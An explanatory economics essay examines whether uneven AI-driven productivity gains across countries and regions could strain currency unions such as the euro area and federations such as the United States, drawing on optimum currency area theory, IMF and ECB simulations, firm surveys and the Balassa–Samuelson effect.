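# Uneven AI productivity gains and the stability of currency unions and federations

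## What members of a currency union give up

A currency union is a group of states that share one currency and one central bank. The largest is the euro area, where 21 countries with about 350 million people use the euro and the European Central Bank (ECB) sets one interest rate for all of them. Eight West African states share the CFA franc, and eight small Caribbean territories share the Eastern Caribbean dollar. Regions inside a single country are in much the same position. Ohio and Texas both use the dollar, and neither can set its own interest rate. Unlike the euro area, the United States is a federation, as are Canada and Germany. The states or provinces of a federation share a central government with its own taxes and spending. Here, "member" means either a country in a currency union or a state or province in a federation.

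A shared currency lets a Portuguese firm sell in Finland without the trouble and cost of changing money, and sign a ten-year contract there without exchange-rate risk. In return, each member gives up an interest rate set for its own conditions and an exchange rate that can move, both of which a country with its own money can use when its economy moves out of step with its neighbours'.

Losing a national interest rate and exchange rate does little harm while members' economies rise and fall together. It can do a lot of harm after an asymmetric shock, a change that affects members differently, so that they need different interest rates or relative prices. Europe had such a shock after 1990, when unification set off a spending boom in Germany alone and the German central bank kept interest rates high to hold down inflation. Countries that had tied their currencies to the German mark in the European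 Monetary System had to keep their own rates high as well, even without a boom. Kirrane (2018), in *Implications of EMU for the European Community*, attributes Britain's forced exit from that system in September 1992 to this divergence, together with an unusual turn in the saving of British households. Britain could let the pound fall, but a euro member would first have to bring back its own currency.

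Artificial intelligence could be a shock of this kind. Philip Lane of the ECB's Executive Board warned in a March 2026 speech that slow or uneven diffusion of AI could cause productivity to diverge among euro members, affecting investment and wages across the union (Lane 2026, *AI and the euro area economy*).

### Two regions and a shift in demand

The economist Robert Mundell, in *A Theory of Optimum Currency Areas* (1961), gave the standard account of what members lose. In his example, two places, A and B, start with full employment and balanced trade. Buyers then turn from B's goods to A's. Wages and prices in B do not fall quickly, so firms there lay people off. A's firms cannot keep up with orders, and prices there begin to rise.

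If A and B have their own floating currencies, B's currency loses value. B's goods become cheaper for people in A, A's goods become more expensive for people in B, and buyers gradually return to B's goods. With a shared currency, this adjustment cannot happen. The common central bank can loosen credit until B's unemployed are back at work, which causes inflation in A, or it can keep prices steady in A, which leaves B with its unemployment. A compromise would leave some inflation in A and some unemployment in B.

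The Princeton economist Peter Kenen, in *Currency Areas, Policy Domains, and the Institutionalization of Fixed Exchange Rates* (2000), wrote this story out as a small model with rigid prices. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose that in both places people save 20 cents of each extra euro of income, pay 30 cents in tax and spend 30 cents on the other place's goods. Call these shares *s*, *t* and *m*. If buyers switch purchases worth *u* from B's goods to A's, and the two places are otherwise alike, Kenen's equations reduce to

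change in income = ± *u* / (*s* + *t* + 2*m*)

with a plus for A and a minus for B. Take incomes of 100 and a switch of 5. The change is 5 / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6), or about 4.5 in each direction. The possible responses then work out like this:

| Response | Income in A | Income in B | A's trade surplus with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 | −4.5 | 2.3 |
| One lower interest rate for both, until B recovers | +9.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
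| Higher interest rate in A, lower in B | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B's currency depreciates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plus in A's column means demand that a fully employed economy cannot meet, which causes inflation. A common interest rate low enough to end B's slump therefore doubles A's overheating. Separate interest rates fix both job markets but widen the trade gap, because B then spends more than it earns and borrows the difference from A. Only a change in the exchange rate fixes both job markets and the trade gap. In practice, a country with a floating currency tends to get the last two rows together, since a lower interest rate sends investors elsewhere and weakens the currency. For the same reason, a country cannot give up its exchange rate and still set its own interest rate. With a fixed exchange rate and free movement of capital, money would leave B as soon as its central bank cut below A's rate.

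Depreciation makes B's people poorer, since they pay more for A's goods. It works as a policy instrument because, as Mundell noted, workers will often accept a loss of real income through the exchange rate that they would refuse as a pay cut.

Mundell's paper has another, less famous example, in which the East of North America makes cars and the West produces lumber. Carmakers become more productive, so there are too many cars and too little lumber, and unemployment appears in the East, where productivity rose. Dellas and Tavlas (2010), in *An Optimum Currency Area Odyssey*, doubt this. Higher productivity should make carworkers more valuable to employers, and a permanent gain should also draw in investment, so demand in the East may rise as much as supply. On their account, the net effect on jobs and trade depends on how people and firms respond. This leaves open which member of a currency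 union would need the lower interest rate after an uneven productivity gain from AI.

### Substitutes for the exchange rate

Mundell asked how large an area should share a currency. His answer depended on what could replace exchange rate changes, and he proposed the movement of labour. If B's unemployed workers move to A, B's surplus of workers and A's shortage both shrink. Kenen explains that trade also rebalances, because the people who move no longer have to import A's goods, and whatever they buy from B counts as B's exports. An optimum currency area is therefore one within which people move easily, whatever the national borders. Taken strictly, this rule would give every small area with persistent unemployment its own currency. Mundell thought that absurd, because each extra currency adds to the costs of converting money and comparing prices, which have to be weighed against the gain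 in stability.

Ronald McKinnon argued in 1963 that the loss also depends on how open an economy is. In a small country that imports much of what it consumes, a fall in the currency soon raises the cost of living. Workers then ask for higher wages, and the price advantage from the weaker currency disappears. Such a country therefore loses little by giving up its own exchange rate, while a large country with a big domestic sector loses more.

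Kenen's 1969 contribution had two parts, diversified production and a common budget. If a country exports many products, they will rarely all fail at once, and when one does, workers can move to other industries. The drop in exports also does less damage to investment. With a common budget, when one region slumps, its people immediately pay less tax to the central government and money for unemployment benefits flows in, without anyone having to make a new decision.

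These criteria do not add up to a single score. Dellas and Tavlas note that a small economy is usually open, which favours a shared currency, but also specialised, which counts against one. Within a union, a small member also gives up more control. Luxembourg's economy hardly moves the euro area's averages and Germany's moves them a great deal, so the common interest rate will suit Germany more often. Mundell eventually favoured a European currency, which seems to put him on the other side of the argument. *Mundell, the Euro, and Optimum Currency Areas* (2000) traces this position to a later model, from 1970. In that model, people across the union hold claims on one another in the same currency, so a bad year in one place draws on everyone's savings.

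### The one price that can still move

Economists speak of the real exchange rate: one member's price level relative to another's, in a common currency. If *E* is the price of A's money in units of B's, the real exchange rate is *E* × (prices in A) / (prices in B), and over a year

change in real exchange rate ≈ change in *E* + inflation in A − inflation in B.

In a currency union *E* is always 1, so relative prices can change only through a difference between the two inflation rates. Suppose A's prices have to rise by 10 per cent relative to B's. A floating exchange rate can make that adjustment in weeks. With a shared currency, it takes five years if inflation is 3 per cent in A and 1 per cent in B, which averages to the ECB's 2 per cent target if the two are the same size. If A will not accept inflation above 2 per cent, B needs five years of zero inflation. To achieve that, B may have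 to deliberately cut wages and prices relative to A's, a policy economists call internal devaluation.

The phrase "giving up the exchange rate" is slightly loose, because members of a currency union keep a real exchange rate. They can no longer change it quickly by moving the nominal rate against other members, which leaves slower adjustment through wages.

### With and without a common treasury

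All this applies to American states as much as to euro members, yet hardly anyone proposes that a state have its own currency. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of floating exchange rates, argued in the early 1950s that the states can share a currency because they are subject to a single fiscal and monetary authority and have given up the right to restrict the movement of goods, people and capital between them. Dellas and Tavlas collect the relevant passages.

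The euro area has a monetary union but mostly lacks a fiscal one. Its independent central bank makes decisions that bind every member. Goods, capital and workers can cross borders freely, though language differences make moving harder for workers than in the United States. According to Kirrane, governments chose in the Maastricht Treaty, which set up the euro, to keep their own budgets, under rules meant to limit deficits and debts, and to leave the common budget very small. Each member therefore taxes, spends and borrows on its own account, in a currency it cannot issue.

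In the two-region example, B's income falls by 4.5, so at a tax rate of 30 per cent its tax payments fall by about 1.4. In the euro area, B's government has to borrow the 1.4 or cut spending by as much. In a federation where those taxes go to the centre, the central government collects 1.4 less from B and 1.4 more from A, so no government has to borrow. Kenen sees this as a reason to combine a monetary union with a fiscal federation, but holds that a monetary union can exist without one. Kenen adds that the changes in tax revenue cancel out only if one region loses what the other gains. If a shock lowers income in one member and doesn't affect the others, the central government still loses revenue.

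States in a federation, like members of the euro area, cannot set their own interest rates, and they have even less control over the currency because they are not sovereign. Germany is both a federation with transfers between its own states and a member of a currency union with very few transfers between countries.

### The argument in four steps

The case that AI could strain currency unions and federations goes like this:

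1. AI raises productivity much more in some members than in others.
2. Such a gap calls for different interest rates or different relative prices.
3. The substitutes available inside a union are too weak.
4. The part of the gap that nothing absorbs leads members to leave, or to block common decisions.

Each step needs the ones before it, so the argument fails if any of them does.

Estimates of the average gain differ widely. Lane cites Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Lane also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI and other automation could add up to 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, thinks fast adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year in the euro area (Stanciuc, 2026,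 *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*).

A union's trouble comes from differences between members, which an average does not show. Two invented cases illustrate the sizes involved. In both, two members of equal size start at an income of 100, and AI raises productivity more in the fast member than in the slow member.

| | Fast member after ten years | Slow member after ten years | Fast member's lead |
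|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gap case | 104 | 102 | 2% |
| Large-gap case | 140 | 110 | 27% |

Over ten years, Vujčić's upper figure compounds to roughly 104 and McKinsey's to 140. The slow member's figures are assumptions, and neither case is a forecast.

Unequal productivity gains do not necessarily call for different interest rates. Nobody loses income in either case, unlike in the shift in demand that Mundell started from, where A's gain was B's loss. The need for different rates depends on where the gains arise and how they affect spending, and the dispute over the car industry shows that even which country would need the higher rate can be unclear. If relative prices had to move by the whole of the lead, which is an extreme assumption, an inflation difference of two percentage points a year would complete the adjustment in one year for the small gap and about twelve for the large one.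 The ECB sets one policy for all members, as it did when it held rates on 29 October 2026 (Koroes (2026), in *ECB holds rates as it waits for 'additional information'*).

The third step should be easier to defend for the euro area, which has no common treasury, than for the United States or Canada. If it also holds for federations, their budgets must be worse at absorbing a lasting gap than a recession. That is possible, because the payments stop when a recession ends, whereas a gap like the large one could keep money flowing in the same direction for decades.

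History offers little support for the first half of the fourth step, in which discontented members leave the union. Kenen observes that currency unions do not usually break up unless their countries break up too, and no member left the euro during the crisis of the early 2010s. Blocking common decisions is much easier. EU law requires unanimity for most decisions on tax and for the ceiling on the common budget, so one discontented government can block them.

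## How uneven AI gains are across countries and regions

The argument starts from the claim that AI will raise productivity much more in some members than in others. National statistics cannot yet confirm or refute this. In the March 2026 speech, Lane noted that experiments with single tasks show encouraging gains, while the effect on whole economies remains elusive. Estimates of the gap between members therefore come from simulations and from surveys of how firms and workers use AI.

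### Exposure, adoption and saving

Many of the simulations for Europe use a method that Acemoglu worked out for the United States. Acemoglu treats production as a long list of tasks, some of which AI can take over or speed up, and estimates the gain as

gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks where firms adopt it × cost saving per task

Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), set out the American numbers:

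- AI can help with tasks that make up 19.9 per cent of the wage bill.
- For 23 per cent of those tasks, using AI costs less than it saves.
- Where firms do use it, labour costs fall by 27 per cent. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so total costs fall by about 15 per cent.

The product is about 0.7 per cent over ten years, close to the 0.66 per cent that Lane cites. Simple multiplication works here because of Hulten's theorem, which says that when changes are small, a saving on one task adds to national productivity in proportion to that task's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 1 per cent of all costs and becomes 15 per cent cheaper, the whole economy gains 0.15 per cent. Knock-on effects, such as bookkeepers moving to other work, are small enough to ignore. The theorem is less reliable for large changes, and the method leaves out new industries and faster scientific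 discovery.

Members can differ on each of the three numbers. Exposure depends on what people do at work. AI can help with drafting, checking and summarising, which fill much of a bank employee's day but not a bricklayer's. Luxembourg, with its large financial industry, therefore has a larger share of exposed work than a country with many farms and building sites.

Adoption depends heavily on wages. If an AI tool costs a firm 10 euros for every hour of work it saves, the firm gains when labor costs 40 euros an hour but loses when it costs 8.

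The saving per task probably differs as well, since some firms reorganise their work around a new tool better than others. Misch and colleagues use a single figure for every country, so their results don't reflect any such differences.

Because the formula multiplies, moderate differences in each factor can produce a large difference in the gain. Two invented members show this:

| | Exposed tasks | Adoption | Saving per task | Gain in TFP |
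|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wage member with many banks | 25% | 28% | 15% | 1.05% |
| Low-wage member with many farms | 18% | 12% | 15% | 0.32% |

The first member has 1.4 times the exposure of the second and 2.3 times the adoption, and gains more than three times as much. High wages and office work tend to go together, so the same countries usually have both advantages.

### The ECB's average and the small-gap case

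Lane's speech included scenarios from ECB staff for the euro area as a whole. In these, AI can help with tasks worth 40 or 50 per cent of GDP, a share that either stays constant or rises by ten points over a decade. AI raises productivity in those tasks by 40 per cent. If adoption is slow, matching the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, 40 per cent of employees use AI after ten years. If adoption is fast, it follows the path since the launch of ChatGPT, rising from 26 per cent of employees after two years to 40 per cent after three, and then rises ever more slowly.

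The ECB estimates that slow AI adoption adds around 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and fast adoption 0.3 to 0.4. Multiplying the slow-adoption inputs together would give at least 6.4 per cent over ten years, three times the ECB's result. Staff must have scaled the inputs down, presumably for labour's share of costs and because AI users do not use it for every task where it could help. The Reuters reporter Canepa gave Lane's ten-year totals as at least 1.5 percentage points with slow adoption and more than 4 with fast adoption.

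Stanciuc reports that Vujčić gave the same range in December 2026, with roughly half the gain if adoption is slower. The ECB's estimate had not changed in nine months, even though AI models had improved a great deal.

In the small-gap case, the slow member's 102 matches the ECB's slow scenario, since an extra 0.2 per cent a year adds about 2 per cent in ten years. The fast member's 104 matches the top of the fast scenario's range. The ECB's numbers are averages for the euro area, but the small-gap case applies them to single members, as if one adopted AI at the fast pace for a decade while the other adopted it at the slow pace.

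Income may also rise by more than TFP, because firms usually buy more equipment when workers become more productive. In standard growth models, income eventually rises 1.5 times as much as TFP, or slightly more, which would make the fast member's lead a little over 3 per cent instead of 2.

### A simulation for 31 countries

Averages for the euro area cannot show whether one member could realistically lead another by 2 per cent. Misch and colleagues provide better evidence because they applied the formula to 31 European countries separately. They measured exposure by weighting each occupation by its share of wages in each industry. For adoption, they looked at which countries and industries had taken up AI in the past and tested whether wages, capital costs, industry concentration, digitalisation or workers' education explained it, and found that wages mattered most.

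Misch and colleagues lowered the average adoption rate from 23 to 18 per cent of exposed tasks because European wages are lower than American ones, and let it vary with wages across countries and industries. They combined these adoption rates with a range of published exposure measures to produce 44 scenarios. They assume the gains arrive within five years, whereas Acemoglu assumed ten.

| Cumulative gain in TFP over five years | Average of the 31 | Luxembourg | Romania |
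|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, same adoption everywhere | 0.8% | nearly 1% | 0.5% |
| Preferred scenario, adoption varies with wages | 1.1% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Middle half of the 44 scenarios | | 0.8% to 2.95% | 0.3% to 0.7% |

In the first row, only the mix of industries and jobs differs between countries, and Luxembourg gains about twice as much as Romania. Once wages affect adoption, Luxembourg gains more than four times as much. In Misch and colleagues' preferred scenario, adoption rates explain most of the variation between countries, followed by the mix of industries. The mix of jobs within each industry hardly matters.

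The difference between Luxembourg and Romania is a little over 1.5 points in five years. If it grew by the same amount over the next five, it would be about 3 points in ten years, which is of the same order as the small gap. The Luxembourg–Romania difference is close to the widest on the map, and it overstates the problem for the euro area because Romania does not use the euro. The nearest equivalent to Romania among the members is probably Bulgaria, which joined in 2026 and also has low wages. Germany and Spain, for example, would be much closer together.

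The simulation suggests that richer countries gain more, so AI could slow poorer members' efforts to catch up. Experiments with individual workers seem to show the opposite pattern. In one that Lane cites, people doing professional writing tasks with ChatGPT finished 40 per cent faster, and the less able writers gained most. These results are compatible because the experiments compare workers who all have the tool, while the simulation is largely about which firms will pay for it.

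Ireland does not fit the rule that rich countries gain more. Misch and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Antonin Bergeaud, using the same formula, which gives the euro area a total gain of 2.9 per cent. Belgium gains most, at 3.3 per cent, while Ireland, one of the richest members by GDP per head, gains only about 1.5 per cent. This is probably because the profits of foreign multinationals make up a large part of Irish GDP and wages only a small share, so savings on labour raise the total less. The highest and lowest gains in Bergeaud's simulation differ by 1.8 points, almost exactly the small gap.

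Regulation could also change these numbers. Misch and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that rules halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply. National licensing rules for occupations and the EU's AI Act would then each cut Europe's gain by around 15 per cent, and data privacy laws by 10 per cent. Licensing rules are more likely to widen a gap between members because they differ from country to country, whereas the AI Act is the same in every member state and mostly lowers the average.

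### What firms report

Surveys of firms show a less tidy pattern than the simulations imply. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, analysed answers from senior managers at 5,067 firms in 12 euro countries in December 2025. The managers said whether their firm used AI not at all, experimentally, moderately or significantly. The results are weighted by the economic importance of each type of firm. The sample leaves out banks and other financial firms, as well as Luxembourg, which gains most in the simulation.

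About 70 per cent of firms used AI in some way, from 85 per cent in the Netherlands down to 65 per cent in Ireland and 52 per cent in Italy. Only 7 per cent called their use significant. Some of the countries in between change places when the question is how deeply firms use it:

| | Any use | Moderate or significant use |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 82% | about 35% |
| Austria | 81% | 47% |
| Germany | 77% | 47% |
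| Euro area | about 70% | 38% |
| Greece | about 70% | 41% |
| France | about 70% | 22% |

Finland ranks near the top on the first measure and below average on the second. Greek firms report nearly twice as much moderate or significant use as French firms, although French wages are much higher. A model in which wages drive adoption does not easily explain this gap. Part of it may arise because Greek and French managers mean different things by "moderate".

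The survey also allows a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose the euro area as a whole reaches 104 after ten years, and each country's gain is proportional to its share of firms using AI. If any use counts, the Netherlands would reach 104.9 and Italy 103.0, a gap of 1.9 points. If only moderate or significant use counts, Germany would reach 104.9 and France 102.3, a gap of 2.6 points.

Counting only significant use would put the Netherlands, where 23 per cent of firms are significant users, at 113. This figure is much less reliable because the euro area has so few such firms, but it shows how much depends on what counts as adoption. If only significant use raises productivity, members are much further apart than the headline figures suggest.

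Ferrando and colleagues found that firms using AI did not, on average, report significantly higher productivity than other firms, except in information technology and research. A French study they cite found a productivity advantage mainly among firms that developed AI themselves, and none among firms that bought it. If that holds elsewhere, differences in AI adoption will lead to smaller differences in income than surveys of users suggest.

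Whether the adoption gap is closing also depends on the measure. The share of workers using AI rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025, according to Lane, and by the end of 2026 it was above half. As this share approaches 100 per cent, countries with low adoption have more room to rise than countries with high adoption, so the gap could narrow. Depth of use is not close to any such limit. Firms that already use AI plan to invest more in it than firms that don't, which would widen the gap.

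On the other hand, many firms seem to lag because they don't know what their competitors are doing. In an experiment within the same survey, firms underestimated the share of similar firms investing in AI by an average of 18 percentage points. When researchers told a random half of them the true figure, those firms raised the share of their planned investment going to AI by nearly 2 percentage points. Some lagging firms should therefore start to catch up as they learn what others are doing.

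### Federations, and the difference between using AI and making it

The task formula also applies to American states and Canadian provinces. New York has more exposed work than Wyoming, and Ontario, with its banks, has more than Saskatchewan. But wage differences, the largest source of variation in the IMF simulation, are much smaller between American states than between Luxembourg and Romania. Based on the formula alone, the gains from using AI should be more even across the United States than across Europe. A firm with offices in ten states can also introduce the same tool in all of them, in one language and under mostly the same federal law.

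Most of the leading American AI developers are based in two states, California and Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Microsoft and Amazon have theirs in and around Seattle. According to Lane, the seven largest American technology companies, all heavily involved in AI, make up about 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. In the comparable European index, the two big companies most exposed to AI, the Dutch chip-making machine manufacturer ASML and the German software firm SAP, together account for about 4 per cent.

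The production of AI is much more concentrated than its use, including across countries. Ferrando and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, the same share as in the euro area. Yet digital investment made up 27 per cent of investment in the United States in 2025, and only 13 per cent in the euro area. Lane also reports that nearly 30 per cent of European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved abroad, mostly to the United States.

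How much this concentration matters for a union depends on whether a region has to make AI to gain from it. Lane thinks it mostly doesn't. If the models and data centres that producers pay for also raise users' productivity, users need to invest less themselves. Euro area payments for intellectual property located in the United States have risen fivefold in ten years, which suggests that European firms already work this way. Users then become more productive but pay licence fees to producers, and where those fees end up depends on who owns the companies.

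The euro area has few AI producers, so it faces less risk of a regional gap caused by AI production than the United States does. California could pull away from Mississippi because of the AI companies based in California, even if firms in both states used AI equally well. No euro member has a comparable advantage, although ASML gives the Netherlands a smaller one.

### Access to models and computing power

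Firms can adopt only the AI that suppliers will sell them. In October 2026 Lane said that the most advanced models are developed mainly in the United States and China, according to Europe Data's *AI adoption helping to 'reshape the euro area economy', says ECB's Lane* (2026). In December Vujčić said that the United States hosts around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity, China around 15 per cent and Europe less than 5 per cent.

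European firms can rent computing power from elsewhere, so a low share does not by itself stop a Portuguese firm from using AI, but it does make the firm dependent on decisions made in other countries. Vujčić gave the example of June 2026, when a US export-control order led the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, including in Europe. EU officials held talks with Washington, and access returned in July.

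A suspension like this one would hurt Europe without necessarily widening the gaps between its members. The suspension applied to Europe generally, and members would lose roughly in proportion to how much they relied on the models. Dutch firms would probably lose more than Italian ones, so a long suspension would narrow the gap between members by holding back those that are ahead.

The danger to a currency union would be a US export rule that gave some European governments access and refused others. American states face almost no such risk, because US export rules do not restrict sales between states.

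Computing power could matter much more if AI starts to do a large part of scientific research. Some of the higher estimates that Lane describes assume that it will, making computing power one of the main inputs into innovation. Members could still rent it in principle, but if demand outstripped supply, or governments reserved capacity for their own firms, a member with its own large data centres could have an advantage that its neighbours would find hard to copy.

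### Whether the official estimates are out of date

All these figures rest on assumptions about how fast firms take up AI, and some of those assumptions are already out of date. In the ECB's slow scenario, 40 per cent of employees use AI after ten years, but the actual share reached that level in 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Vujčić also said that the typical user saves around three hours a week. If half of all workers save three hours out of 37, that is 4 per cent of all working time, or a little over 2 per cent of total costs. This already equals the slow scenario's ten-year gain.

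The cost assumptions may also be too cautious. Acemoglu's 23 per cent adoption rate reflects the cost of deploying AI at the time of the underlying study. Misch and colleagues note that if those costs fall quickly, the rate could be around 80 per cent and the gains three and a half times as large.

Self-reported time savings do not measure output, and workers who save three hours may spend them on work that adds little, such as longer emails. Lane points to the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a major new technology lowers measured productivity at first, while firms spend money on reorganising, and raises it only later. Lane also mentions the "weakest link" problem, in which tasks that are hard to automate hold back everything that depends on them.

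In November 2026 economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, and that AI use is "wide but shallow" (Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026)). The ECB survey's finding that 7 per cent are significant users fits that description. At the end of October, Lane still regarded AI's effects on productivity as uncertain (EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026)).

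The slow scenario looks out of date on how many people use AI, but may still be about right on how much they get out of it. The fast scenario is probably the better starting point for the average, though the actual figure could be further above it than below it.

A higher average gain would also tend to come with a wider gap between countries. Across the middle half of the IMF scenarios, Luxembourg's gain ranges from 0.8 to 2.95 per cent and Romania's from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The gap between them is 0.5 percentage points at the low end of these ranges and 2.25 at the high end.

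If AI were so cheap that firms everywhere found it worth using, wages would no longer affect adoption. Raising adoption from 23 to 80 per cent in the IMF scenario where it is the same everywhere gives gains of about 3.5 per cent for Luxembourg and 1.7 per cent for Romania. Luxembourg's gain is then about twice Romania's, compared with more than four times in the preferred scenario, but the gap in percentage points is slightly larger.

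### What a large gap would require

In the large-gap case, the fast member reaches 140 after ten years and the slow member 110. The task formula yields only the slow member's 110, even with inputs about as high as the published ones allow. The highest exposure in the ECB scenarios is 60 per cent of GDP. If adoption is 80 per cent and AI saves 40 per cent of the labour in each task, or about 21 per cent of total cost, the formula gives a gain of 10 per cent. Hulten's theorem is only a rough guide for a change this large, and extra investment would add something, but 140 is still well out of reach.

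The fast member would therefore need gains that the formula leaves out, such as faster research, new industries, or robots that take over physical work. The 140 follows McKinsey's estimate, which counts other automation as well as AI. The slow member's 110 in the large-gap case works out at about 1 per cent a year. That would be a good result by the OECD's projections, which Lane reports as 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity in countries with high exposure and widespread adoption.

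Something would also have to stop the slow member from copying the fast one. Software is easy to copy, and members of a currency union trade freely. Firms in the slow member could buy the same tools, hire the same consultants or open a branch in the fast member to learn how firms there use them.

The history of computers suggests that this may not be enough. Cryptocraft's *Mind the Gap* reports that output per hour rose by 88 per cent in the United States and by 30 per cent in the euro area between 1995 and 2025. It says earlier research linked the widening gap to the greater spread of information technology in the United States. European firms could buy the same computers, but American firms invested more in them and put them to use faster and more effectively.

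Both cases can be compared with that divergence, which opened a lead of 45 per cent in thirty years, or about 13 per cent per decade, though technology was probably not the only cause. The small gap would be about a sixth as large, and the large gap about twice as large. During the divergence, the United States and the euro area had separate central banks and a floating exchange rate between them, which two members of the euro would not have.

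## Which productivity gains pull members apart

When one member of a currency union becomes more productive than another, the lack of a floating exchange rate between them matters only if their relative prices need to change. The more productive member becomes richer, but whether its prices should rise, fall or stay the same relative to the other's depends largely on which industries became more productive.

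### From productivity to relative prices

Economists divide an economy into tradables, such as cars and software, which one member can sell to another, and non-tradables, such as haircuts and nursing, which people buy where they live. In 1964 Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson separately worked out how productivity gains in the two sectors affect a country's price level. Kikuchi (2026), in *Balassa–Samuelson in the Long Run*, gives a short derivation. It assumes workers can move freely between the sectors, so both pay the same wage, and that trade keeps the price of tradables the same everywhere.

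Write w for the hourly wage in the fast member, AT and AN for output per hour in tradables and non-tradables, and PT and PN for their prices. If prices equal labour costs, then

PT = w / AT and PN = w / AN

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the wage and gives PN / PT = AT / AN. The same holds in the slow member, whose symbols carry an asterisk. Since PT is the same in both,

PN / PN* = (AT / AN) / (AT* / AN*)

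The overall price level is an average of the two prices, weighted by what people spend on each. The tradable prices cancel out when the members are compared, and for small percentage changes this leaves

q = n[(aT − aN) − (aT* − aN*)]

- q is the change in the fast member's price level relative to the slow member's, in other words the change in the real exchange rate.
- n is the share of spending that goes on non-tradables, assumed to be the same in both members.
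- aT and aN are the growth of productivity in the fast member's tradables and non-tradables.
- aT* and aN* are the same two rates in the slow member.

Suppose that *n* is 0.6 and that productivity in the slow member does not change:

| Gain in tradables | Gain in non-tradables | Wages | Price of non-tradables | Relative price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | +10% | +8% | +4.8% |
| 6% | 6% | +6% | 0 | 0 |
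| 2% | 10% | +2% | −8% | −4.8% |

In the top row, a car plant that makes 10 per cent more per hour can raise pay by 10 per cent without raising its prices. Hair salons must match that raise to keep their staff, but they are only 2 per cent more productive, so a haircut costs 8 per cent more. In the bottom row, the salons make the big gains while the car plant holds wages down, so haircuts get cheaper.

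In the middle row, which matters most for a currency union, the fast member has become 6 per cent more productive and pays 6 per cent higher wages, yet no relative price has to change. A productivity gap by itself is therefore not a reason for separate currencies. Even the changes in the other two rows are fairly manageable. A change of 4.8 per cent spread over ten years needs an inflation difference of about half a percentage point a year, and nobody has to take a pay cut.

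### Whether prices behave this way

The euro area is a good place to check the formula because exchange rate movements can't affect relative prices between members. *Real Exchange Rates and Sectoral Productivity in the Eurozone* (Berka, Devereux and Engel, 2013) compares prices for 146 types of consumer goods and services across members from 1995 to 2009, and matches them with productivity figures for nine countries. Higher productivity in tradables went with a higher price level, and higher productivity in non-tradables with a lower one, as the formula predicts. The pattern is clear only after allowing for unit labour costs, which are wages relative to output per worker. With productivity held constant, members with higher labour costs had higher prices. Berka and colleagues suggest that institutions such as trade unions and labour law move wages independently of productivity.

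Kikuchi also found the predicted direction on average in a wider comparison that includes countries with floating currencies. But when Kikuchi put actual productivity growth into standard trade models, the predicted changes in real exchange rates were only a fraction of the actual changes, and for some countries they had the wrong sign. The models did well only when Kikuchi also gave them actual wages. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how relative prices should change in response to a productivity gap, but a poor guide to how they will actually change, since wages can move much further than productivity justifies.

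### Where AI's gains fall

For most of the twentieth century, productivity grew fastest in factories and on farms, which belong to the tradable sector. AI could be different, because it helps with tasks that fill the working day in schools, hospitals and public offices. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, simulated the consequences in a model of the world economy with seven regions and three sectors. The figures here are for the region made up of the EU and Switzerland:

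| Sector | Examples | Share of GDP | Jobs highly exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tradable | health, education, retail, construction | 64.2% | 60% |
| Tradable | farming, most manufacturing, hotels | 22.9% | 40% |
| AI-intensive | finance, IT, pharmaceuticals, consulting | 12.9% | 82% |

The AI-intensive sector is also tradable, and the model treats it separately because AI affects it most. Each sector's productivity gain is proportional to its exposure to AI and to an index of how prepared the region is for AI. The model starts from a ten-year gain in American TFP of 1.5 per cent in a low scenario and 4.3 per cent in a high one. In the high scenario, GDP ends up 5.4 per cent higher in the United States, 4.4 per cent higher in the EU and Switzerland, and 2.7 per cent higher in low-income countries. The gains are about a third as large in the low scenario.

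In the simulation, the currencies of the regions that gain most from AI fall modestly in real terms, the dollar most of all, although textbook theory predicts a rise. The United States gains more in non-tradables than other regions do, so its services become relatively cheaper. Cerutti and colleagues liken this to an inverse Balassa–Samuelson effect and conclude that AI could reduce the traditional role of exchange rate adjustment.

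The effect depends on a small difference in exposure between sectors. In the EU and Switzerland, about 55 per cent of jobs in the two sectors that trade, weighted by size, are highly exposed to AI, against 60 per cent in non-tradables. For the United States the figures are roughly 64 and 67 per cent. Productivity therefore rises almost equally in tradables and non-tradables, which is close to the middle row of the haircut example. A slightly different mix of industries would reverse the effect. AI-intensive industries make up 36 per cent of European tradables. In a member where they made up more than about half, productivity would rise more in tradables than in non-tradables, and the price level would rise. Luxembourg may be such a member because of its banks.

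The model has one region for the EU and Switzerland, so it yields no result for prices between, say, Belgium and Croatia. Its exposure figures can still be put into the formula for the small and large gaps. Treat the fast member's leads of 2 and 27 per cent as leads in productivity, and let non-tradables make up 60 per cent of both output and spending:

| Where the fast member's extra gain arises | Change in its relative prices, small gap | Change in its relative prices, large gap |
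|---|---|---|
| Entirely in tradables | +3% | +44% |
| In both sectors, in proportion to the European exposure figures | −0.1% | −1% |
| Entirely in non-tradables | −2% | −21% |

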